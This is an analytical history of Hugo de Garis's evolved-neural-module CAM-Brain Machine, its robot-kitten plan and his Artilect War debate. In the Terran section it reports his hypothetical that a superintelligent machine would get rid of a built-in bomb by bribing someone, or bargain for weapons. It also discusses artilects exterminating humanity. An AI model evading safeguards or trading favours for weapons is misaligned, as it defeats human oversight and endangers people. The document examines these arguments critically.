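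The team used the same formula to evolve a detector for square waves. One input pattern repeated three ones and three zeros, and the other repeated five ones and five zeros. Over 90 ticks the module fired 62 times for the first pattern and 14 times for the second. Half of each pattern is ones, so in the long run a circuit can't distinguish them by counting spikes and has to respond to their timing.

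De Garis and colleagues considered their line detector important to the whole project. They modelled it on the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering neurons in the cat's visual system that fire strongly when a line of light has a particular orientation and speed. The module received signals from a 12 by 12 grid of inputs. In one test, one row fired per tick, from top to bottom, and then the cycle repeated. In the other, 12 randomly chosen inputs fired at each tick.

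After several hundred generations, the top five circuits produced between 29 and 35 more ones for the moving line than for the random input. The exact figure varied from test to test because each test used a new random input, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky pattern.

The team called this "quite an achievement", but the test was too easy to show that the module detected motion the way a cat's neuron does. They did not report testing a vertical line, a slower line or one that moved upwards. Every input in the line test also fired exactly once every 12 ticks, so a module could have scored well by responding to that rhythm without detecting motion. De Garis had set a harder task in 1994, when he used his older, more complicated model to evolve a retina that had to report a line's speed and direction.

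De Garis and colleagues knew that a detector needed more counterexamples. They proposed the "Dagwood approach", named after a comic-strip character who makes enormous layered sandwiches. The experimenter would present several patterns one after another, clear all signals between them and add up the scores. Suppose two patterns should produce a high output and four a low one, and each lasts 100 ticks. A silent module would be right for 400 ticks out of 600. The team suggested presenting the high-output patterns for longer. At 200 ticks each, the silent module would be right only half the time.

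### Little from the machine itself

Later work was also in software. In November 1999 Buller and colleagues reported a module that converted frequency into delay, waiting longer to start firing when the incoming spikes were further apart. Its quality score, the average share of output bits that matched the target, was 0.974, but they measured this on the same examples they had used to evolve it. Their memory module passed all its tests on new inputs, so it is much better evidence that evolved circuits could handle unfamiliar cases.

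The bibliography site researchr lists a 2000 conference paper by de Garis, Korkin and two others, *Simulating the Evolution of 2D Pattern Recognition on the CAM-Brain Machine*, whose title shows that they were still simulating. When de Garis and Korkin introduced the machine to general readers, they illustrated its evolved modules with the output of the 1998 multiple timer, which they labelled as software simulated. The distinction was easy to miss, and McLennan credited the machine with producing the modules in March 1999, the month he gave for its completion.

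Papers about evolution on the actual hardware did not appear until 2001. De Garis and colleagues presented one in Long Beach, California, and another in Seoul. A third, *Initial Evolution Results on CAM-Brain Machines*, is listed on researchr. The abstracts of the Long Beach and Seoul papers give the machine's speed and capacity, but no task that a circuit performed and no score. There is therefore very little public evidence that the hardware evolved anything better than the software had.

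At least one later group of researchers stopped relying on evolution. In *Handcrafting pulsed neural networks for the CAM-brain machine*, Eeckhaut and Van Campenhout (2003) designed the machine's circuits by hand, a task its inventor had hoped to make unnecessary.

### Evolvability

Evolvability is how readily a given kind of circuit evolves to perform a desired function, and de Garis never found a way to guarantee it. He and his colleagues conceded in 1998 that "not all neural net modules evolve as one would wish". In 2001 he wrote that some modules did not evolve at all and that no theory guided the work.

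With no theory to predict whether CoDi circuits could do a given job, an engineer had to start a run and see. If the score stopped rising, the task might be impossible for a module of that size, the fitness formula might reward the wrong thing, or the search might need more generations. The engineer could not tell which from the score. The CBM would have made each attempt faster, but someone still had to decide what to try next.

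The modules also had limited capacity. De Garis and Korkin showed the output of one that had evolved to follow a random curve. It followed the curve fairly well for a while and then strayed from it. They proposed dividing long signals into slices and evolving a separate module for each slice, which makes each task easier but uses up modules quickly.

Small failure rates would have caused large problems in a full brain. If one task in ten had failed to evolve (an invented figure), people would have had to redesign 6,464 of the tasks for a brain of 64,640 modules. The modules that did evolve would still have made mistakes. In a chain of 20 modules, each right at 97.4 per cent of ticks like Buller's converter, the final output would be right only 0.974²⁰, or 59 per cent, of the time if mistakes were independent and any one of them spoiled the output.

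In a real chain, some modules would ignore a stray spike and others would amplify it, so the chain might do better or worse. The published experiments don't show which, because the experimenters chose each module's inputs, while most modules in a brain would receive the imperfect outputs of other modules. The team could have evolved each module on the real outputs of the one before it, but then any later change to the first module might have ruined the rest.

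### "Superior engineering, but inferior science"

De Garis and colleagues wrote that they had no idea how the line detector worked. They accepted this as a drawback of evolving circuits and described the result as "superior engineering, but inferior science". They expected that once engineers had millions of modules, only "a few die-hard analysts" would want to know how any particular one worked.

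McLennan thought this was too pessimistic about science. The machine's users would know the complete structure of every module, and in principle they could record every signal in it. Nobody could understand such a record by looking at it, but a determined analyst might find a way to study it by computer. He added that science often begins "in the middle", with people who can reproduce a phenomenon before they understand it.

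The amounts of data support him, at least for single modules. Recording one bit for each of 13,824 cells over 1,000 ticks takes 1.7 megabytes, which any computer of 1999 could store. The experimenter could also cut a fibre, run the same test again and see what changed. This would be easier than it was for Thompson, because a CoDi module doesn't depend on the quirks of one chip. Recording a whole brain would have been much harder, since the machine's 131 billion cell updates a second would have produced 16 gigabytes of data each second.

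De Garis and colleagues' claim that evolved circuits could outperform anything human engineers could design is also doubtful, because their published modules did not. An engineer can compute an exclusive-or with a single logic gate and build an exact timer from a simple counter. The line detector comes closest to doing a task that is awkward to design for by hand, but the lack of understanding is an engineering problem there too. Without knowing whether the module responds to motion or to rhythm, nobody can predict how it will respond to different input from a robot's camera.

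### A kitten for the cameras

De Garis and colleagues considered an artificial brain with nothing to control "rather useless", so they planned a robot kitten. They called it Robokoneko, from the Japanese words for robot, child and cat, and later Robokitty. They chose a kitten partly because it was cute. Anyone could judge whether it behaved like a kitten, and they hoped that media attention would bring in money after their funding ended in 2001. In *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, an abstract for a talk in the United States, de Garis described the robot as "purely a means to show off" the brain.

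The kitten was to be about 25 centimetres long and weigh about 3 kilograms. The design had 23 motors.

| Part | Motors |
|---|---|
| Back legs | 8 |
| Front legs | 6 |
| Neck | 3 |
| Joint between front and back of the body | 2 |
| Tail | 2 |
| Mouth | 1 |
| Camera zoom | 1 |

The kitten would also have a camera for an eye, two microphones for ears, a gyroscope and touch sensors. Its brain would stay in the CBM and control its body by radio. According to McLennan, the group wanted it to run, pounce, play with a ball, meow with various emotions and show a short attention span.

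De Garis told Berkeley Lab in January 1999 that he would have succeeded if the kitten could keep an average person amused for half an hour. This was a sensible test of a toy, but people can find quite simple machines amusing, so it was a poor test of a brain. McLennan expected the battery to last 20 to 30 minutes, so the kitten might not have run long enough to pass.

### Evolving the movements

The kitten exposed a weakness in the plan to evolve everything at electronic speed. The CBM was that fast only when it had a target curve in memory, and no such curve existed for walking. Someone had to try out motor signals to find which ones would make this particular body walk.

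Testing the circuits on a real robot was impractical because evolving one module could take 60,000 trials, which would last a week without a break even at ten seconds each. McLennan pointed out that a person watching the robot also couldn't have judged the trials accurately enough, because fitness typically rose by only about 1 per cent each generation.

The group therefore turned to Working Model 3D, a commercial program that simulated the kitten's materials, motors and movements on an ordinary PC. Genobyte wrote software to connect it to the CBM. But the PC was so much slower that the CBM would have been idle nearly all the time. If the PC needed one second to simulate a trial (another invented figure) and the CBM needed 91 microseconds to run the circuit, the CBM would have been busy for about one ten-thousandth of the time.

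Even this was too slow with the full model of the kitten, so the group replaced that model with a crude body made of blocks. They also wrote approximate starting values into the first chromosomes by hand instead of beginning with random ones. They planned to improve the resulting modules in the full simulation and then on the real robot. By March 1999 they had used the block model to evolve a walk, a veer to the left, a bow, a stretch, an arching of the back and a movement called "breast stroke". McLennan was impressed by these movements but noted that nobody yet knew whether the later steps would work.

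De Garis and colleagues called simulation "a necessary evil" and expected only a very small proportion of the modules to control movement. Most would deal with vision, hearing and decisions, and could evolve at full speed. This is a fair defence of the machine, but the public would judge the project by the kitten's movements.

By the time of their popular article, de Garis and Korkin had changed the procedure. They would first evolve the movements in Working Model 3D, then use the resulting motor signals as target curves for the CBM. This let the hardware run at full speed again, but only after the PC had done the difficult part. The CBM would evolve a network to reproduce a curve the team already had, which a small amount of ordinary memory could have replayed perfectly.

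A network would be more useful than a recording if it adjusted the movement to what the body was doing. In 1998 the team had planned to feed the state of all 23 motors, and perhaps signals from gyroscopes, back into each movement module, which could have made such adjustments possible. But learning only to match a fixed curve does not train a module to make them, so if the kitten slipped, its legs would keep making the same walking movements in the air.

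Because each module had limited capacity, even a fixed movement would have needed many of them. Suppose one module can follow a curve for 200 ticks and the brain runs at 500 ticks a second. Each module then covers 0.4 seconds of one motor's movement, so a two-second pounce using all 23 motors needs 5 × 23 = 115 modules. McLennan had understood the plan as roughly one module for each behaviour.

### Was the kitten ever built?

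The kitten seems to have existed only as a computer simulation. Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* reported in January 1999 that the group would not build the robot until they had finished working with the simulated cat. McLennan wrote two months later that they did not want to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a body before they knew they could evolve its movements. Genobyte was to build the robot when the group was ready.

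The expected completion date kept getting later. In December 1998 de Garis and colleagues planned to build the first artificial brain in 1999, and in January 1999 Berkeley Lab expected the kitten within a couple of years. In an article that was online by February 2001, a few months before the project ended, de Garis and Korkin still predicted that the kitten would be running around the laboratory "in about 2 years".

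### Wiring the modules by hand

Building a brain from the modules, even perfect ones, also required someone to decide what each module should do and which others it should connect to. De Garis and colleagues left these decisions to human "brain architects". The team planned to begin with systems of about ten modules and work up to hundreds, thousands and eventually the full 32,768.

One of the team's first ideas was a system of about a dozen modules to recognize handwritten capital letters. Some modules would detect features, such as three lines meeting halfway up the left side, which would suggest an E or an F, among others. Other modules would combine these features using "and" and "or". A final group would pick the letter with the strongest signal, probably by having each letter's signal suppress the others. The team warned that this final group might not be trivial to build from CoDi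 modules.

McLennan saw a contradiction in the group's plan to design the connections among 32,000 modules themselves when they considered a single module of about 1,000 neurons beyond human design. De Garis had argued in 1994 that systems as complex as brains would probably have to evolve because people could not design them. McLennan found it odd that nobody seemed to have considered evolving the connections too, but he was willing to give the group the benefit of the doubt because it had already solved so many problems.

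De Garis could have answered that people often build systems too complicated to understand in full detail. A chip designer can work with adders and memories without thinking about each transistor because an adder gives the right sum for every pair of numbers it can receive. A CoDi module had been shown to work in only a few tests, and its designer did not know how it worked. Hand wiring therefore needed the kind of reliability that de Garis had given up when he chose evolution.

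McLennan's alternative would have been difficult too. In the final version of the machine, each of 64,640 modules could have 188 inputs, for a total of about 12 million possible links. Each link would need 18 bits to identify one of the 258,560 module outputs, so a chromosome encoding all the wiring would be about 219 million bits long, some 2,400 times as long as a module's. The architects could have shortened it greatly by fixing most of the links in advance. They would still have needed a score that rose a little whenever the brain got a little better, and de Garis's own test, which depended on whether people were amused, was too slow to provide one. At half an hour per trial, 10,000 trials would have required 5,000 hours of people's time.

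De Garis told Berkeley Lab that his task for 1999 was to design the architectures, "starting with one module, then 10, 50 and up to 32,000". In 2001 he and his colleagues were still publishing papers about single modules.

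## The end of the project at ATR and Starlab, 1999 to 2002

De Garis had to leave ATR before he had connected any modules on the new machine. Most of the evidence about how the project ended comes from him. He described the project's troubles in his manuscript early in 2001, while he still expected to succeed, and wrote a shorter, more bitter account after it had collapsed. Damien Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, reposted this second account to a mailing list. In it de Garis blames two unnamed men, clearly Michael Korkin, the CBM's designer, and Walter de Brouwer, the head of Starlab. De Garis was hardly neutral, since he had lost his machine and had put his own money into Starlab.

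### Leaving ATR

De Garis had long been unhappy with his group manager at ATR, and he was working alone again after Felix Gers left for a doctorate in Switzerland. According to de Garis, he then discovered that the manager put his own name on journal papers he had contributed nothing to. When the manager asked to be added to one of de Garis's articles, de Garis refused and told him that people in the West would consider this corrupt. Relations "soured fast", and ATR told de Garis he could stay only until the end of 1999.

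The quarrel was probably not the main reason de Garis had to leave, since two thirds of the division's 100 or so researchers had to go at the same time, so he felt "only half fired". He wrote that after a decade of economic trouble in Japan, the whole division seemed too speculative to fund. His contract was also close to its end. He was certainly frustrated with Japanese culture, and the profile *Hugo de Garis* gives this as his reason for leaving, but by his own account he had no choice.

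ATR closed the host laboratory, Human Information Processing Research Laboratories, on 28 February 2001, a year after de Garis left. The date comes from a notice on ATR's website. The CBMs became reliable only in mid-2000, so the laboratory had about eight months to use its machine for real experiments.

### Starlab

De Brouwer, a Belgian businessman, had founded Starlab in 1996 with Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab. It was a private institute for long-term research, with the slogan "a place where 100 years means nothing". Its scientists worked on subjects including intelligent clothing, stem cells, protein folding and the possibility of time travel. The institute employed more than 100 scientists of over 30 nationalities when it closed, according to *Starlab*, a physics forum post by christaltman.

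Starlab depended on outside investors, although much of its research was unlikely to earn money soon. Some people had doubts about this before de Garis arrived. In *Re*, a mailing list reply, Spudboy100 (1999) quoted another member who found Starlab's website "starry-eyed" for a business receiving millions of euros and doubted that one institute could be competitive in so many fields.

De Garis moved to Brussels in February 2000, a month after his second wife died. He later wrote that he was not fully functional at the time. He had said in Times Higher Education that his new group's task that year was to create an architecture for the brain, and he was already planning a second machine for a billion neurons. Starlab bought a CBM early in 2000 for about $500,000 and received it in the summer.

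That year de Garis also won a grant from the Brussels government, which he put at a million dollars, to build an artificial brain that would give a small robot hundreds of behaviours. He had received $400,000 for the work at ATR, according to the wiki article *Hugo de Garis*, which quotes his web pages. He also wrote on those pages that the Brussels grant was over a third of the government's total budget for scientific research. That would make the total less than $3 million, which seems very little for a regional government, so he may have meant one particular programme.

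The million-dollar grant was twice the price of the machine, yet Starlab did not finish paying for it. De Garis did not explain how much of the grant had arrived, or whether Starlab could spend it on a machine it had already ordered. The profile *Hugo de Garis*, written while he was in Brussels, mentions "serious funding problems". Starlab was paying his salary, but not giving the project the support it needed. In *Discovery Channel Special*, Christopher Altman, who shared living quarters with de Garis there, also recalls a shortage of research grants. His page is mostly about his own achievements, so it is only weak supporting evidence.

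### A machine that ran for a month

The CBM caused trouble as soon as it arrived. In the account that Broderick reposted, de Garis wrote that Starlab's old building had inadequate air conditioning and that the power often failed when someone turned the machine on. The CBM needed about 1,500 watts, less than many electric kettles, so the wiring must already have been close to its limit, unless the machine had an electrical fault. De Garis blamed the building, but he thought the failures had convinced de Brouwer that the machine was a dud.

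Starlab then moved to a much bigger building with proper cooling and wiring, where de Garis said the CBM worked well at once. He dated the move to November 2001, but Starlab had gone bankrupt five months before that, so he almost certainly meant November 2000.

By the time the machine worked, de Brouwer and Korkin were fighting over the unpaid part of the price. De Garis told de Brouwer that the CBM met its specifications, but he believed de Brouwer was too preoccupied to read his emails. Whenever de Garis mentioned the contract, de Brouwer would "explode like a petulant child". De Garis did not press him harder because he had invested $100,000 of his own money in Starlab.

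Korkin sent de Brouwer a threatening email, which only made de Brouwer angrier. Korkin later switched off the machine remotely, through the internet connection he used to update its firmware. De Garis complained that Korkin cared more about his money than about the research, but acknowledged that Starlab owed him the money, though he did not say how much. Korkin's company was small and had spent years on the machine, and turning it off may have been his only leverage.

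In mid-2001 Starlab seemed likely to get a bridge loan, part of which would pay Korkin. De Garis left for his summer conferences expecting the machine to be running again when he returned. But Starlab closed on 12 June 2001, after it lost an important group of investors because of the dot-com crash.

Starlab was still pursuing expensive new projects shortly before it failed, perhaps while the CBM sat unused because of an unpaid bill. In *Re*, a reply to Broderick's post, Graps (2002) recalled that the company had invited her to interview for a job managing a robotic telescope project in Barcelona. She asked to postpone the interview, and Starlab folded two months later. Its Barcelona branch survived as an independent company.

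In about 16 months at Starlab, de Garis saw the CBM running for "about a month". It is unclear which month. If the machine worked as soon as Starlab moved in November 2000 and ran for only a month, Korkin would have switched it off around the end of the year. But early in 2001 de Garis wrote that his team had "recently started using" it to evolve modules. Setting it up may have taken longer than he remembered, or the machine may have run for several short periods.

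### The four machines

The Belgian speech-processing laboratory later transferred its CBM to a bioinformatics company, also in Belgium. ATR, Starlab and Korkin had the other three.

In the summer of 2002, de Garis thought the machines in Japan and Belgium were "probably gathering dust" and that Korkin might be playing with his own. He was guessing, since he and Korkin no longer even emailed each other.

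### Did money or the method stop the project?

De Garis blamed money and the quarrel. In the account that Broderick reposted, he wrote that an artificial brain "could have happened in 2001/2002" but would now have to wait for a second machine.

De Garis was right that failed experiments did not end the project. ATR's cuts affected most of a division, and Starlab's bankruptcy closed all of its research in Brussels. The CBM also did what its designers had promised for single modules. De Garis saw it evolve them in a few seconds and called this "breath taking". In his 2001 manuscript, he wrote that his team could evolve a module to detect whether a line was moving up or down. This was harder than the 1998 detector's task, which was only to distinguish a moving line from random input. But he gave no score to show how well the new module worked.

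But the quarrel cannot explain everything, because Korkin switched off only one of the four machines. De Garis did not mention anyone building a brain, or even a small system of connected modules, on the other three. Their owners may have lacked the staff or had other interests, so this is only weak evidence against the method.

A stronger reason for doubt is that the team could have taken the first step towards a brain without a CBM. In 1998 it had considered connecting about a dozen modules to recognize handwritten letters. Twelve modules contain

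12 × 13,824 = 165,888 cells.

ATR's old CAM-8 could update 200 million cells a second. It could have run all twelve modules at about 1,200 ticks a second, ignoring the time needed to pass signals between them, which is more than twice the team's minimum for controlling a robot. Evolving the modules would have taken up to 69 minutes each, or about 14 hours for all twelve. Even if only one attempt in ten had succeeded, the machine would have finished in about six days.

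The difficult part would have been choosing twelve tasks that evolution could solve and that together would amount to recognizing a letter. De Garis had few people to do this at ATR, which may be why the letter recognizer remained an idea.

Another explanation for the failure is that de Garis had no route from single modules to a brain. The best evidence is what he wrote before the collapse. Early in 2001 his team was still testing one module at a time, and he expected this to take another year or so. If too few modules evolved well, he might have to change the fitness measures or even the neural model in the chips. After the single-module tests, the team would build systems of tens of modules, then hundreds, then thousands. He called designing the architecture "a huge task" that would take several years.

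On 26 February 2001, less than four months before Starlab closed, de Garis (2001) announced in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* that his team was "starting to design and build" the brain. He had given himself this task for 1999 and given it to his Starlab group for 2000. By his own schedule, then, he could not have finished the brain in 2001 or 2002 even if Starlab had paid Korkin in full.

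The profile *Hugo de Garis*, whose author greatly admired the CBM, also points out that a user can specify the exact output wanted from a timer, but nobody can do so for a skill like interacting with other minds. The author expected the machine to need substantial changes before it could become part of a complete AI system with memory, perception and action. De Garis told him that real AI was still many decades away because "we still haven't a clue how the brain works". The people designing his artificial brain therefore had no biological plan to copy.

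None of this proves that the method was unworkable. De Garis had got several kinds of module to work together in Lizzy, although with much finer signals than CoDi's. He never got as far as connecting CoDi modules on the CBM, so the combination was never tested. But after eight years he had not shown how to connect them, and he was already planning the next machine. He hoped to build one about 1,000 times as powerful within four years for a few million dollars, and then another every four or five years.

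The work therefore stopped in 2001 because of the quarrel and a lack of money, but these do not explain why de Garis had not built an artificial brain by then, or even a small working part of one. The late chips explain some of that delay, but not the missing experiments that an older machine could have run.

### Utah and China

De Garis's later projects are a rough test of his explanation, because he no longer depended on Korkin or on a $500,000 computer. At Utah State University he and his assistants learned to program the chips themselves. He announced a "Brain Building Center" there in 2002 and applied for grants. According to the wiki article *Hugo de Garis*, he later said he could create up to 50,000 modules on a commercial FPGA board for less than $3,000. That is about 6 cents per module, compared with nearly $8 on the CBM.

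In 2002 he also turned to quantum algorithms, which he expected to make evolution unnecessary. A quantum computer can hold a superposition of all the possible chromosomes of a given length and calculate their fitnesses in one operation. De Garis concluded, in a passage that Broderick also reposted, that it could search the whole space at once. But measuring the result gives only one random chromosome and its score. The best general method, Grover's algorithm, makes good chromosomes more likely to appear, but it needs about 2^(*N*/2) steps to find a single best string of *N* bits. For the 2,048-bit chromosomes of his doctoral work, that is 2^1,024 steps, a number with 309 digits. He would still have needed a method that uses partial successes, as evolution does, and nobody in 2002 had a quantum computer large enough to try his idea.

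De Garis moved to China in 2006 and returned to evolved modules. The four-year China-Brain Project began in 2008 with three million yuan (about $436,000), less than the price of one CBM. The project produced papers, and in November 2010 he published a 400-page book about building brains from evolved modules, but he retired before the four years were over, without having completed a brain. With so little money and time, the project was a limited test of evolved modules.

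## The case for and against building artilects in the 2001 manuscript

De Garis wrote in *The Artilect War* that others would build an artificial brain if he failed, so he did not think his forecast depended on his own machines. He finished the second version of the manuscript in 2001 and published the book in 2005. In the manuscript, he argued that engineers could build artilects before 2100, then set out the case for each side in the dispute he expected to follow.

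### Could anyone build an artilect?

De Garis started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. He reckoned that if this continued until 2020, engineers could store one bit on one atom. An object the size of an apple has about 10²⁴ atoms (a trillion trillion), so it could store about that many bits.

Even one doubling a year would not reach 10²⁴ bits by 2020. A gigabyte, a generous memory for a computer in 2001, is about 8.6 billion bits, and 19 doublings turn this into only 4.5 × 10¹⁵. At one bit per atom, that would fill less than half of one layer of a cube of 10²⁴ atoms, which has 10⁸ layers. Reaching 10²⁴ bits would take another 28 doublings, until about 2048. Commercial memory chips in 2020 still used many thousands of atoms for each bit. But a delay of a few decades does little to weaken a forecast about the late 21st century.

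Heat is a more serious problem, and de Garis spent several pages on it. In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer found that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. Ordinary logic gates erase information constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the output doesn't show which.

A reversible gate's inputs can be recovered from its outputs. De Garis's example was the Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. If the first input is 1, the gate swaps the other two; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. When the third input is 0, the third output is 1 only if the first two inputs are both 1, so the gate computes an AND. Sending the outputs through a second Fredkin gate restores the original inputs. A computer made of such gates could work out an answer, copy it, and run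 backwards to its starting state without erasing anything.

De Garis concluded that "heatless" circuits could fill a solid block of any size, up to an asteroid. He was right that an ordinary design would fail. At room temperature, erasing one bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the apple erased all its bits every femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the switching time he assumed, it would give off about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, some 16 times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Reversible circuits would have to cut that heat by a factor of three thousand trillion to reach the 1,000 watts of a small electric heater. Real circuits also lose energy in other ways, and those losses generally grow with speed. Reversible computers therefore have to run slowly to stay cool, but de Garis wanted his to run about as fast as atoms can switch.

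De Garis assumed that an asteroid-sized computer would have 10⁴⁰ atoms and could therefore perform 10⁵⁵ bit flips a second. He estimated that the human brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, each processing 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. By these estimates, the computer would be 10³⁹ times faster than the brain.

He thought even this was much too low, because artilects would be quantum computers. He assumed that such a computer could test every possible string of bits at once, and he assumed it again in 2002, when he hoped to replace evolution with quantum algorithms. In Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this idea the "fundamental misstep" of popular writing about the subject. Grover's quantum search algorithm needs far more than one test, and according to *Local Hamiltonians in Quantum Computation* (2008), Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard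 and Vazirani proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better if the problem has no structure to exploit. *Quantum Technology for Economists* (2020) explains that the much larger speed-ups depend on such structure, which some problems do have.

Speed and size alone would not make a machine intelligent, as de Garis partly conceded in his February 2001 essay, where he called them only prerequisites. By 2008, when the best supercomputers were close to his figure for the brain, he wrote that they were still far from intelligent by human standards. He expected neuroscientists to supply what was missing once they had molecule-sized tools for studying the brain. As evidence that intelligence could be built, he cited pregnancy, which turns the molecules in a woman's food into an intelligent, conscious being.

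That is a good argument that human-level machines are possible, but it doesn't show that machines could reach "trillions of trillions" of times the human level. To support that claim, de Garis imagined plotting people's IQs against features of their brains, such as the number of connections per neuron, and extending the line. But an IQ score only ranks a person against other people, so a score of a trillion would mean nothing, and his huge numbers are actually ratios of bit flips.

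De Garis calculated that a machine with ordinary human abilities, thinking a million times faster, could do the work of a four-year doctorate in 30 seconds. That alone would alarm many people enough to cause the dispute he foresaw. He weakened the example by adding that an asteroid-sized machine could do the same work in picoseconds. Light travels only 0.3 millimetres in a picosecond, so hardly any of the asteroid could contribute.

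### The Cosmist case

De Garis wrote the Cosmist chapter with more feeling than the rest, and admitted that he had chosen the names of the two camps to favour the Cosmists. Two of his six Cosmist arguments are predictions that companies and armies would have too much invested in smarter machines to stop. The predictions may be right, but they aren't reasons to want artilects.

De Garis thought the strongest argument for building artilects came from the size of the universe. Humans live for about 80 years on a planet orbiting one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and he did not think the universe would "give a damn" if they died out. Artilects could live for ever, leave the Earth and perhaps find out how the universe works. He therefore thought stopping evolution at the human level would be a "cosmic tragedy".

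But if losing humans is insignificant on the scale of the universe, so is never building artilects. An asteroid is nearly as negligible in a galaxy as a person is. If artilects would matter because of what they could understand and experience, humans matter for the same reason, regardless of the number of stars.

De Garis also wanted something to worship. He despised traditional religion, but as he got older and his friends began to die, he felt the need for it more. Cosmism would be a religion for scientists, with gods that people could build. This plausibly explains why someone might become a Cosmist, but it gives a person who doesn't feel the awe no reason to become one. One reader whose email de Garis answered in chapter 8 plainly didn't feel it. If artilects were by definition beyond human control, the reader asked, why not stop just short of them? The reader suggested putting each machine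 in front of a mirror and destroying it if it recognized itself. De Garis answered that many Cosmists would call this murder, and then repeated the attractions of building gods.

In the February essay, de Garis wrote that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He did not explain this figure, but it is close to his ratio of processing speeds, and he offered no other way to measure worth. Measured by processing speed, each supercomputer of 2008 would have been worth nearly one person, although he did not consider those machines intelligent.

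De Garis's best argument for building artilects is a story in which an alien with godlike technology visits Earth three billion years ago, when the only life is bacteria. The alien alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular life, which means there will be no plants, no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis asked whether that would be a tragedy, and expected most people to say yes, even though the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria".

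The story works because it makes the reader look back from the winning side. Anyone deciding whether to build artilects is in the position of the bacteria, except that bacteria can't make plans, love their children or care about being eaten. Bacteria also survived, and still live almost everywhere, while the Cosmist accepts that humans may not survive. The alien's change is permanent, as human extinction would be, whereas people who decide against artilects this century can change their minds in the next.

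De Garis said that humans are too stupid to know what the artilects' equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth would be. That is probably true, but it also means he could not know that it would be worth the risk.

De Garis also argued that people are born to explore and will build artilects as surely as Hillary climbed Everest. But they are born with a fear of death too, which he expected to be stronger in most of them.

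### The Terran case

The Terrans can oppose building artilects without showing that the machines would be hostile. De Garis thought artilects would be far too complex for anyone to design, so engineers would have to evolve them, as he evolved his modules. He considered the ability to produce circuits too complex to understand the great strength of his method, and he expected the Terrans to use it against him. They would argue that if nobody can tell from an artilect's circuits how it will treat people, nobody can calculate the risk or sensibly call it acceptable, and that the only way to keep the risk at zero is never to build one.

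Testing in the factory would not help much, because a machine of human intelligence might improve itself beyond control during the test. De Garis's readers suggested other safeguards. One wanted a bomb inside every machine. De Garis replied that this could not work for a network on which the whole economy depended, and that a clever machine would try to get rid of its bomb, perhaps by offering somebody a cure for cancer in return. He thought a machine without access to weapons could bargain for them too. Another reader pointed out that humans had not exterminated the apes, and de Garis responded by pointing to how humans treat cows and pigs.

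These replies don't prove that every safeguard would fail, but the Terrans only need to show that safeguards might fail. Their argument is weakest in its demand for "zero" risk, because a ban on artilects has risks too, and de Garis forecasts that it would lead to a war that kills billions. Suppose the Terrans could prevent artilects by killing five million Cosmists. Counting only the roughly six billion people alive in 2001, this would be expected to save more lives than it took if the chance of extermination was above 1 in 1,200. If the war killed three billion people, the chance would have to be above one half.

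A Terran could answer that extinction also prevents all future generations, so a much smaller risk of it would be worth fighting over. That may be right, but the answer still depends on comparing risks, which the case for zero risk was supposed to make unnecessary. De Garis wrote in chapter 8 that humanity would be more likely to survive a war among humans than an attempt by artilects to exterminate it. This comparison assumes that artilects would make the attempt, but the Terrans would be fighting to prevent one that might never happen.

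The case also depends on evolution being the only way to build an artilect. De Garis was sure of this, but he had spent his career on that method. If engineers found another method that let them check a machine's goals, the Terrans would have to argue about how good the checks were.

He also gave the Terrans a less respectable argument, that people have an inborn fear of anything strange, and that if billions of them fear artilects, their lives are worse whether or not the fear is justified. He suggested that the same instinct may play a part in racism, which is a good reason both to expect the fear and not to let it settle the question.

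### The Cyborgs and the grain of sugar

Several readers thought de Garis had left out the obvious compromise, which was for people to add computing parts to their own brains a little at a time. Humans would then turn into artilects, and there would be no rival species to fight about. He called such people Cyborgs and said their hope of avoiding the conflict was naive.

De Garis argued that people could avoid a war by becoming Cyborgs only if everyone changed at the same speed. Some people would refuse, and rich countries could afford the change sooner than poor ones. The change would also be enormous, because a few cubic millimetres of his one-bit-per-atom material, about as much as a grain of sugar, could process some 10²⁰ times as much as the brain around it. The owner would look the same as before, but a Terran would see an "artilect in human disguise". De Garis imagined a mother who has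 a grain put into her newborn baby. In his view she has in effect killed the child, because its human thoughts now need only about a trillionth of its mind. Since nobody could recognize a Cyborg from a distance, the Terrans would become more frightened than if they faced only machines.

The example of the baby assumes that what most of a person's processing is for determines what that person is. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, has about four fifths of the neurons in the human brain, but nobody considers it four fifths of a person. The ratio doesn't determine whether the child would still love its mother and care about human things, which is what would matter. People also wouldn't have to start with a whole grain. Someone might add just enough to remember names better, and stop there for ten years.

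In chapter 8 de Garis conceded that a Cyborg's human and artificial parts might be comparable for a while, and he found it "harder to judge" whether nearly everyone might eventually become a Cyborg. He said he had left Cyborgs out as a third camp to keep his scenario simple. By 2008 he had given them a section of their own, though he still expected the Terrans to treat them as Cosmists.

De Garis was right that Cyborgs would not end the dispute, since some people would certainly refuse to become them. But he had much less reason to think Cyborgs would make it worse. He considered only the fear they would cause, and not that people with small implants would have relatives and colleagues without any. A population spread out between human and artilect is also harder to divide into two armies.

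### Terran in public, Cosmist in private

For about ten years de Garis presented both cases without choosing. His friends told him it was hypocritical to demand a choice from humanity and not make one himself, so he chose. In the book, which he hoped to turn into a Hollywood film, he wrote, "So publicly I'm Terran." He took that position because he was trying to raise the alarm, but he added, "Privately I'm Cosmist."

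De Garis seems to have been sincerely conflicted about building artilects. His second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants. He wanted to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain and dreaded being remembered as the father of gigadeath, his word for deaths in the billions. But he kept building. He argued that stopping would be premature because machines of nearly human intelligence were decades away, and for the next 30 or 40 years artificial brains would clean houses, teach children and do dangerous work. He also argued that the public should have plenty of time to discuss a question that concerned everyone's survival, and that the people building the brains would be the first to see what was coming.

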